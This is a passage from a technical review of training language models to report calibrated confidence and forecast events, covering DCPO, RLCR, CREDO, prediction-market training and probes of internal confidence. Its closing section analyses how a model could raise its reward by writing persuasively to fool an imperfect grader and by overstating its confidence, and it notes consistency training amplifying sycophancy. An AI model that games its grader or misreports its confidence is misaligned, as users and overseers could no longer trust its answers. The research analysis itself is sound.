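Damani and colleagues' theorem would still hold even if the gradients really did conflict, because it compares complete policies, while a gradient describes only the next small step from the current weights. Two objectives can share an optimal policy even if, at some points in training, the step that most improves one makes the other worse. Conflicting gradients can still slow training or leave it stuck at a compromise.

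### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens. The confidence tokens get only a separate reward, which is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the response's own correctness and its group's accuracy.

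This is the absolute-difference reward that Tan and colleagues identified as improper. Suppose a model solves a question 70% of the time and has no information about which of its responses are right. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median target, so a confidence of 0.85 earns the highest expected reward. Squared error with the same targets would favour their mean, 0.70, which is the model's actual accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to calibrated confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper rule.

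The method nevertheless worked well in their tests of Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate optimization | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last row is better evidence of interference than the proposition is. Recombining the two objectives lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE.

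DCPO's small calibration advantage over RLCR has not replicated consistently. On mathematics, Wang and colleagues also found a lower ECE for DCPO than for RLCR (0.12 against 0.14), but Fan and colleagues found a higher one (0.22 against 0.16).

### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR lowers accuracy, while Damani and colleagues report almost no drop. The table compares RLCR with a plain correctness reward in four studies.

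| Study | Model | Test | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5 mathematics sets | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 7 mathematics sets | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4 programming sets | 58.1% | 55.3% |
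| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8 mathematics sets | 64.2% | 65.3% |

Much of the drop in accuracy in Ma and colleagues' study may come from asking the model to state a confidence at all. Their correctness-trained model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, which is 0.9 points above RLCR. On MATH-500, by far the largest of their five sets, RLCR got 90.2% right, against 90.4% for the correctness reward without a stated confidence. The overall difference between these two comes from the other four sets, which are from competitions and have fewer than 50 problems each.

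Fan and colleagues averaged three training runs, so the drops of 2.4 and 2.8 points they found deserve more weight, though both are less than twice the combined standard error. In single runs with smaller models, RLCR raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 3.4 points and that of a 4-billion-parameter model by 0.3. Lee and Lee's three models lost between 0.6 and 7.4 points.

The three Qwen3-8B studies trained on the same collection of mathematics problems but disagree on whether RLCR raises or lowers accuracy. They differ in prompts, maximum response length and the selection of training questions. I expect a developer could avoid most of the accuracy loss, but could not get RLCR's calibration without some risk to accuracy.

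### Reading confidence without sampling it

CREDO, which Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids sampling the confidence as text. After the model has answered and discussed its doubts, a program reads the probabilities of two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes

$$c = \frac{\pi(\text{high})}{\pi(\text{high}) + \pi(\text{low})}.$$

Training can minimize the squared difference between $c$ and a target by ordinary differentiation, as ConfTuner does with its own loss. It doesn't depend on the model sampling a better number, and GRPO's division doesn't affect this loss. Progress can still be slow when confidence is extreme, because the gradient contains the factor $c(1-c)$, which is only 0.001 at a confidence of 0.999. The log score would cancel that factor.

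In one run on mathematics, CREDO had an accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 68.2% for RLCR, an ECE of 0.094 compared with 0.167, and an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.84. Some of the gain comes from giving more weight in training to answers whose correctness differs most from the model's confidence, rather than from CREDO's new way of reading confidence. Without this weighting, accuracy fell to 72.1%.

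Fan and colleagues tested how much sampling contributes to the problem by changing how they read the baseline models' confidence. Instead of the number a model wrote, they used the probability-weighted average of the digits it could have written. Over three runs on mathematics, this raised the AUROC of the correctness-trained model from 0.78 to 0.86 and that of RLCR from 0.83 to 0.85, but RLCR's ECE hardly changed. Sampling a number therefore loses some information about which answers are wrong, but it isn't the source of the overconfidence.

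The training method also matters. ECE was 0.094 when the team used the two special tokens and direct differentiation. It rose to 0.262 when they kept the tokens but trained them through a reward, and to 0.251 when they kept direct differentiation but read the confidence from the digits.

CREDO's target, like DCPO's, averages the response's own correctness with the group's accuracy. Averaging makes training less noisy but biases the readout. If a model solves a question 80% of the time and can detect that one of its eight responses is certainly wrong, the readout that scores best for that response is 0.35, not zero.

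The team also trained a model with an ordinary correctness reward and added a separate output that learned to predict whether each response was right. This simpler design came close to CREDO on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.90, but on programming its ECE was 0.125 against CREDO's 0.052. Unlike stated confidence, both designs need software that reads the model's internal probabilities and shows them to the user.

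## Training models to forecast real events

The models discussed so far stated their confidence in answers that were already right or wrong. A question such as "Will Russia and Ukraine sign a ceasefire before March?" has no right answer yet, so the model answers with a probability. The event happens only once, so nobody can tell from the outcome whether 0.6 was the right forecast. Even when a perfect forecaster gives 1,000 events a probability of 0.6, about 400 of them won't happen.

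### How noisy one outcome is

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and the forecast doesn't affect it. The table gives the Brier loss of several forecasts.

| Forecast | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

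Under a proper scoring rule, the honest forecast has the lowest average loss, but on any single event a forecast closer to the outcome has a lower loss. For example, if an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.9 has a lower loss than the honest forecast of 0.6 whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time.

Over many events, the size of the losses matters too. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.15 better than the honest forecast when the event happens and 0.45 worse when it doesn't, so it scores better overall only if more than 75% of the events happen. The chance of that is 17% with ten events and less than 0.1% with a hundred.

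Smaller errors take much longer to show up. If the true probability is $p$, the honest forecast's advantage over a report $q$ has a mean of $(q-p)^2$ per event and a standard deviation of $2|q-p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For the average advantage to be two standard errors above zero, the number of events has to be about

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}.$$

With $p=0.6$, that means 43 events for a forecast of 0.9 and 384 for a forecast of 0.7. Sampling more responses to each question doesn't reduce this noise, because all the responses to a question are scored against the same outcome.

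Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much noisy outcomes impair learning, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B for getting close to the answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the answer as a probability and scored the model against a random outcome, so an answer of 60 gave a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0. Levy rewarded a third copy only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first copy was right about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged 65% over repeated runs, so the noisy reward gave no improvement over rewarding format alone.

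However, Levy used standard GRPO, which pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1 when it divides by the spread of a group's rewards. Levy acknowledged in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the results for outcome-based training.

### Training on prediction-market questions

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 0.6. Markets supply thousands of questions with known outcomes, along with strong forecasts to compare a model's forecasts against.

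Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date on which it was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was minus the Brier loss, or −1 if the response contained no readable probability. A second experiment added about 100,000 questions that a language model had generated, mostly from news. The questions came in chronological order, and each was used only once because the model could have memorized its outcome on a second pass.

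The team compared standard GRPO with a version that leaves out the division and with ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were, but some responses turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Penalties for these faults made them less common.

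The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Both trained models had used the larger dataset.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained models were nearly as well calibrated as the market, but their Brier losses were much higher because the market's forecasts better distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't.

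In a simulation, the ReMax forecasts still earned $52 on bets costing $433. A forecaster can score worse than the market and make money, because a bet is profitable on average if the forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the price. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, the price is 50 cents and the model forecasts 0.9. The model's expected Brier loss is higher than the market's, 0.33 against 0.25, but it pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average. Nearly all the simulated profit came from questions with prices between 40 and 60 cents.

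### Results in 2026

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions generated from news. In August, Turtel and colleagues published their comparison of five proper rules, for which they trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions. The table includes three of the five rules.

| Model and reward | Test questions | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
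|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, log | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, log | 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, log | 965 generated | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.043 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Brier | 965 generated | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Beta(8,8) | 965 generated | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.095 |

Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight on thresholds near one half, so it rewards a model little for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so low probabilities were important. The main comparison used one training run per rule. When the team repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed.

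Evidence in the prompt also matters. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the gain was 3 points instead of 7. Mantic also found that training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded.

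Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B search for evidence during training. Its ECE on 265 Polymarket questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier loss after training was 0.254, slightly lower than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5 and also lower than the losses of three other frontier models. But a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all five models, so the trained model was still not a useful forecaster on these questions.

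### Past win rates in place of single outcomes

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast, during NFL games, the probability that the team with the ball would win. A Brier reward based on the game's actual result made the model's calibration worse.

They blame the reward, which pulls the forecast toward whatever happened because each outcome is a single draw from the probability the model is trying to estimate. They also blame training on the final probability, which made the reasoning before it incoherent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), raises the related concern that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize it.

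Singh and colleagues' reward instead compares the forecast with the past win rate of teams in similar situations. If 180 of 300 such teams won, for example, the target is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.03, compared with a standard deviation of 0.49 for a single result. To protect the model's reasoning, they either had the model forecast without reasoning or excluded the reasoning tokens from the update.

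When forecasting without reasoning, the trained model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than an untrained frontier model. But its Brier loss was the same as that of the frontier model and a simple statistical table, so it learned about as much from the new reward as the table could provide. The market still forecast slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game.

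Every model in the previous table became better calibrated, so outcome rewards don't always damage calibration. One possible reason for the difference is that all the plays in a football game share one result, so even a large set of plays contains relatively few independent outcomes.

Market prices can serve as training targets for one-off events, which have no past win rate. Levy tried this after models trained on actual outcomes had ended up answering 50% to every question. The smallest model's cross-entropy against market prices fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores measure how closely the models agree with traders, not how accurately they predict events. Xu et al. point out that market prices reduce the noise in the reward but add bias from herding, thin trading and traders' mistakes.

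### Several answers, each with a probability

Many forecasts have more than two possible outcomes. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster one program would run than another by assigning a probability to each of eight ranges of speedup. One reward used the Brier score, which treats the ranges as unrelated categories. Another used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares cumulative probabilities and so accounts for their order. If the true range is the third, putting all the probability on the fourth or on the eighth gives the same Brier loss of 2. The CRPS loss, summed over the ranges, is 1 for the fourth and 5 for the eighth.

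For open-ended questions, a model has to generate the possible answers as well as assign probabilities to them. Puri and colleagues published a reward in March 2026 that scores the whole set of answers together, as the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss. Suppose a model gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3, and the first two are on the reference list of plausible diagnoses. The reward is $2 - (0.36+0.49+0.09)/3 = 1.69$.

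Each confidence has its own Brier term, so the best confidence to report for answer $i$ is the probability $p_i$ that it is right. With three answers, a model that reports these probabilities has an expected reward of $\sum_i (2p_i + p_i^2)/3$. This increases with every $p_i$, so listing the three most likely answers maximizes it.

On medical cases, a set of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average and used 510 tokens, compared with 0.65 correct diagnoses and 1,378 tokens for three separate responses from a single-answer RLCR model. However, the first answer in the set was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put its best answer first.

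### Leakage and the choice of questions

A model can match a market's calibration by copying its prices. In Afifi and colleagues' experiment, the models' Brier losses ranged from 0.186 to 0.215 when they could see the price, and the price's own loss was 0.189. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found the same pattern on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that supplies the market price with its market questions. As of August 11, 2026, none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price.

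The choice of questions also affects scores. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with prices between 10 and 90 cents, which removed the easiest ones, so their Brier losses are not comparable with those from the 2025 Polymarket study. A low loss is hard to interpret without the loss of a market price or constant forecast on the same questions.

Tests on past events can also leak the outcome. A model may have read about the event in pretraining, and a search engine may return an article with the wrong date. Selecting only resolved questions can also hint at the answer. If a question asks whether something will happen by December but was resolved in June, the answer is probably yes. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test therefore included only questions whose scheduled closing dates had passed. They also used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions whose news contained later information.

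Strict filters can also remove legitimate evidence. In one of Afifi and colleagues' examples, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran that month. The filter rejected pages the model tried to open, and one search returned only an article from August 2024. The model then reasoned about Trump's 2024 campaign.

Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid the problem. In *FutureWorld* (2026), researchers trained agents on such questions for eight days with a Brier reward, and the agents' forecasts improved. Live tests also provide the most reliable comparisons with people. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the benchmark's best AI systems have probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.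 Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI systems on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in its summer 2026 tournament, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.935$). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

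It is unclear how much of this progress came from scoring-rule rewards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, describes a fall 2025 survey in which 34 of 39 bot makers used a frontier model. The review also reports that, in live testing, the Qwen3-32B model trained with the log score reached first place in the sports section of ProphetArena, a forecasting benchmark.

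## Whether stated confidence reflects what the model internally represents

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the claims are true, and honest when it matches what the speaker believes. Someone who is 95% sure of many popular misconceptions, and says so, is honest but badly calibrated.

Training can make a language model's stated confidence calibrated while moving it away from what the model internally represents. Suppose an internal measure of confidence is 90% on a group of questions that the model answers correctly 60% of the time. A Brier reward favours writing "60%" on these questions. Whether this is dishonest depends on what counts as the model's belief. A person who has learned to discount her first impressions believes the discounted figure, and perhaps the same is true of the trained model.

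Researchers use the term faithful calibration for agreement between expressed and internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual score for a response of $L$ sentences:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} |d_l - c_l|$$

Here $d_l$ is how decisive sentence $l$ sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1, and $c_l$ is the model's internal confidence in it. If two sentences have decisiveness 0.9 and 0.5 and internal confidence 0.6 and 0.5, the response scores 0.85. The score does not depend on whether the sentences are true, but computing it requires $c_l$, which is hard to determine.

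### Three stand-ins for belief

Researchers cannot directly observe what a model believes, so they use token probabilities, agreement across samples, or the output of a probe as proxies. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is right.

Token probabilities partly measure word choice. Preference training distorts them, and reasoning distorts them further. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, confidence based on answer tokens rose with the number of times the final answer had already appeared in the reasoning.

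Agreement across samples depends on the sampling temperature, which the developer chooses. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature for EF-8B, a forecasting model built on Qwen3-8B. As it rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of responses giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. If agreement were the model's belief, that belief would have changed a great deal without affecting accuracy or stated confidence.

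Researchers fit probes to graded answers, so a probe's good calibration comes partly from the labels. A probe can also pick up information that has little influence on what the model does. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic problems and trained probes on five Qwen and Llama setups. The probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98, but they were near chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. The activations differed when the context contained an error, but this doesn't show that the model believed its answer was wrong.

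Stand-ins for a model's internal confidence also differ from each other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations from just before the answer predicted both stated confidence ($R^2 = 0.39$) and token-based confidence ($R^2 = 0.58$), largely independently. The same activations predicted correctness only weakly (AUROC 0.59).

### How closely statements follow the stand-ins

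Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for a confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared it with the probability each model gave to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Correlation does not measure how far apart the two values are, however. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but their stated confidence was much further from their actual accuracy (an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191) and also further from the token probabilities (an average distance of 0.271 against 0.241).

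Stated confidence may track a model's willingness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Numerical confidence predicted this choice fairly well but correctness poorly, with a median difference of 0.20 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the choice but hardly predicted correctness.

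The largest gaps appear in comparisons with probes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations between its reasoning and its answer, using TriviaQA questions, and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (probe trained on) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
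| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

A constant forecast of 0% would have had an ECE of 0.066 on SimpleQA, which makes the figure there less impressive. But on EntityQuestions, the probe also distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.81.

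In the forecasting model EF-8B, by contrast, the probe and the stated probability separated right from wrong forecasts almost equally well (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758). The probe had a lower ECE (0.044 against 0.093) because the stated probability was wrongly scaled.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from EF-8B's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond sampling noise. The probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases, so the stated probability reflected the model's internal representation better than the written reasoning did.

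### What changes after calibration training

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the RLCR reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier loss fell from 0.504 to 0.166, well below the 0.230 that the model would get by always stating 35.8% confidence.

Guo and colleagues examined the activations from which the model produces its stated confidence. Before training, the model stated high confidence for both right and wrong answers. After training, it stated low confidence for many wrong answers, though its internal representations had changed little overall. They conclude that training sharpened a signal that was already present. The evidence is consistent with that, but similar representations before and after training don't show which signal the model now uses.

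Even after such training, the activations can contain more information than the outputs about whether an answer is correct. Sarfati and colleagues reproduced DCPO, the method with separate rewards for answer and confidence, on Qwen3-8B and tested it on unfamiliar competition mathematics. A probe on the activations separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for the best alternative, token probability. For the original model, the figures were 0.894 and 0.752. However, the probe had a higher calibration error on the DCPO model, with an ECE of 0.143 against 0.125 for the stated confidence after rescaling.

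Xi and colleagues replaced each stated confidence in Qwen3-14B's own responses with the probe's estimate, then fine-tuned the base model on the result. In one response, the model had wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence, which they replaced with 66%. Fine-tuning reduced average ECE on the three unfamiliar datasets from 0.542 to 0.113. Targets based on the model's measured accuracy on each question produced a less well calibrated model, even though they were better estimates of accuracy. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state what its activations already encode, but can only memorize other targets.

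### Learning about topics instead of oneself

A model can become calibrated without using any information about its internal state. Suppose it gets 80% of geography questions and 40% of chemistry questions right, and a test has equal numbers of each. If it writes "80%" beside every geography answer and "40%" beside every chemistry answer, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.71, slightly above RLCR's 0.69 on HotpotQA. An outsider who knew the model's score in each subject could assign the same confidence levels. In the ConfTuner experiment, a trained Llama model judged GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o did, which showed that this kind of knowledge matters.

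Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The predictions came from an added output layer, so the results apply to a trained readout, not to written confidence. On topics held out of training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual probabilities.

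Output consistency measures how concentrated a model's answer probabilities are, whether or not they favour the correct option. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of three others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01. On medical topics held out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their predictions again tracked consistency.

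The predictions that looked best therefore depended on familiarity with similar questions, while the signal that transferred to other topics was closer to introspection. With that signal, predictions outside the training topics were far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer, which are the errors users most need to know about.

### Reading the length of the reasoning

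Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. Across four benchmarks, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used length alone as a confidence signal for eight models on competition mathematics and got AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 for all eight models, a larger drop than for any other signal compared.

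*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that stated confidence also falls as reasoning gets longer, especially in DeepSeek-R1. The drop could reflect difficulty the model had with the question, or long reasoning alone could lead it to write lower numbers. A researcher can separate these explanations by keeping the question and answer fixed and padding the reasoning with text that adds no information. *U-Space* did this for several computed estimates of uncertainty and found that padding alone raised some and lowered others, depending on how they combined the tokens. The same test would work for stated confidence.

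In at least one case, the length of a model's reasoning can't explain much of its confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning, and its average confidence on each question was nearly the same as when it reasoned, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

### Tests that could identify introspection

Comparing several answers to the same question removes the topic shortcut, because the answers share the same topic and difficulty. The geography and chemistry model would have a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. Xi and colleagues' probes scored 0.650 on Qwen and 0.637 on Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer recurred. The probes mostly detected which questions the model could answer rather than which of its answers were right. A low score on this test doesn't rule out introspection, since a model could accurately represent that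 it doesn't know a subject and still be unable to pick its best guess.

Changing the activations gives more direct evidence, because it shows what the written number depends on. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same place after a high-confidence answer to a different question. The stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had no comparable effect. The model had therefore formed something like a confidence estimate before it began writing one. This estimate also contained information that token probabilities did not.

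A model's stated confidence can reflect a real internal estimate that is inaccurate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one linear probe to accuracy and another to stated confidence in three model families. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. Shifting Mistral-7B's activations along a stated-confidence direction changed its average stated confidence on mathematics from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%.

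Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. The cosine is weaker evidence for this than the steering is. For two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correlation between their outputs is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Perpendicular weights can therefore give strongly correlated outputs.

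These intervention studies used models that had not been trained with scoring rules. Repeating them on a model before and after RLCR would help show whether the reward connects stated confidence to the model's internal evidence about its answer. If it does, altering that evidence should change the stated confidence more after training than before.

### Training for consistency with oneself

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should grade sets of responses together as well as one at a time, which would make accurate self-description a training target. For example, a developer could ask a model whether it would refuse a certain request, then send the request and reward the model if it does what it predicted, a check that requires no answer key.

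Calibration is an exception. In their version, the model states a confidence $q$ before answering, then answers $N$ times, and the reward is

$$\text{score}\left(q,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right),$$

where the score is a proper scoring rule and $a_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if not. As Pres and colleagues acknowledge, the model can't compute $a_i$ itself, so this is still scoring against outcomes. It differs from RLCR mainly in asking about the question in advance, where RLCR asks about one finished answer.

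A developer could do without the answer key by defining $a_i$ as agreement with the model's most common answer. This changes the target only where the model is consistently wrong.

| The model's 100 answers | Target from outcomes | Target from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right, 10 scattered errors | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40 right, 60 scattered errors | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 right, 90 with the same error | 0.1 | 0.9 |

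In the last row, a model that states a confidence of 0.9 describes its own behaviour accurately but misleads the user. Outcome scoring penalizes that statement, but the model can correct it only if it can distinguish this case from the one in the first row. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that it often can't do so on unfamiliar topics.

Consistency training also has trivial solutions. A model that always gives the same answer and always reports certainty is perfectly consistent, and training could produce such a model by changing its answers instead of its descriptions. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency with ordinary training rewards or limiting how far the model can drift. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy.

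Agreement is still attractive as a target because it needs no labels. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried it on Gemma 3 4B and reports a negative result in the pre-registered experiment and a positive one only in later work. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) first trains a model to state its agreement rate on many unlabelled questions, then corrects those statements with a small set of graded answers.

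## What a scoring-rule reward leaves open about honesty

Suppose a model does have a single internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A proper scoring rule favours writing that number down, but only under four conditions:

- somebody scores the statement;
- the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones;
- the model's report has no effect on the outcome;
- the model maximizes this reward and no other.

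Tan and colleagues similarly assume in their theorems a fixed set of right answers, an evaluator that recognizes them and a model that maximizes its reward. School mathematics with an answer key comes close to meeting these conditions, but a published forecast of a bank run may not.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A training program never has access to the truth, only to the grader's verdict. The best report is therefore the probability that the grader will accept the answer. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the best report is

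$$q = ap + b(1-p).$$

Suppose a model believes its answer is right with probability 0.7, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The model then maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 0.725, close to the honest 0.7. If persuasive writing raises the grader's acceptance of wrong answers to 60%, the best report becomes 0.845. The model's reported confidence would then be perfectly calibrated to the grader's verdicts but 14.5 percentage points higher than its belief that the answer is right.

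RLCR rewards the answer as well as the confidence, so the model also gains by writing persuasively. Its expected reward is the square of the acceptance probability, and persuasive writing raises that reward from 0.53 to 0.71. A worse answer can even get a higher reward than a better one. A persuasive answer with a 50% chance of being right has an acceptance probability of 0.775, compared with 0.725 for a plainly written answer with a 70% chance.

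A developer who knew both error rates could correct the reports by computing $(q-b)/(a-b)$, which equals $p$. But $b$ depends on how the model writes, and estimating it requires a sample of answers that somebody has checked more reliably. The problem is therefore worst for answers that people can't check, such as a long legal argument or a new piece of research. Graders have to rely more on presentation for these answers, and the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, even when the answers were bad.

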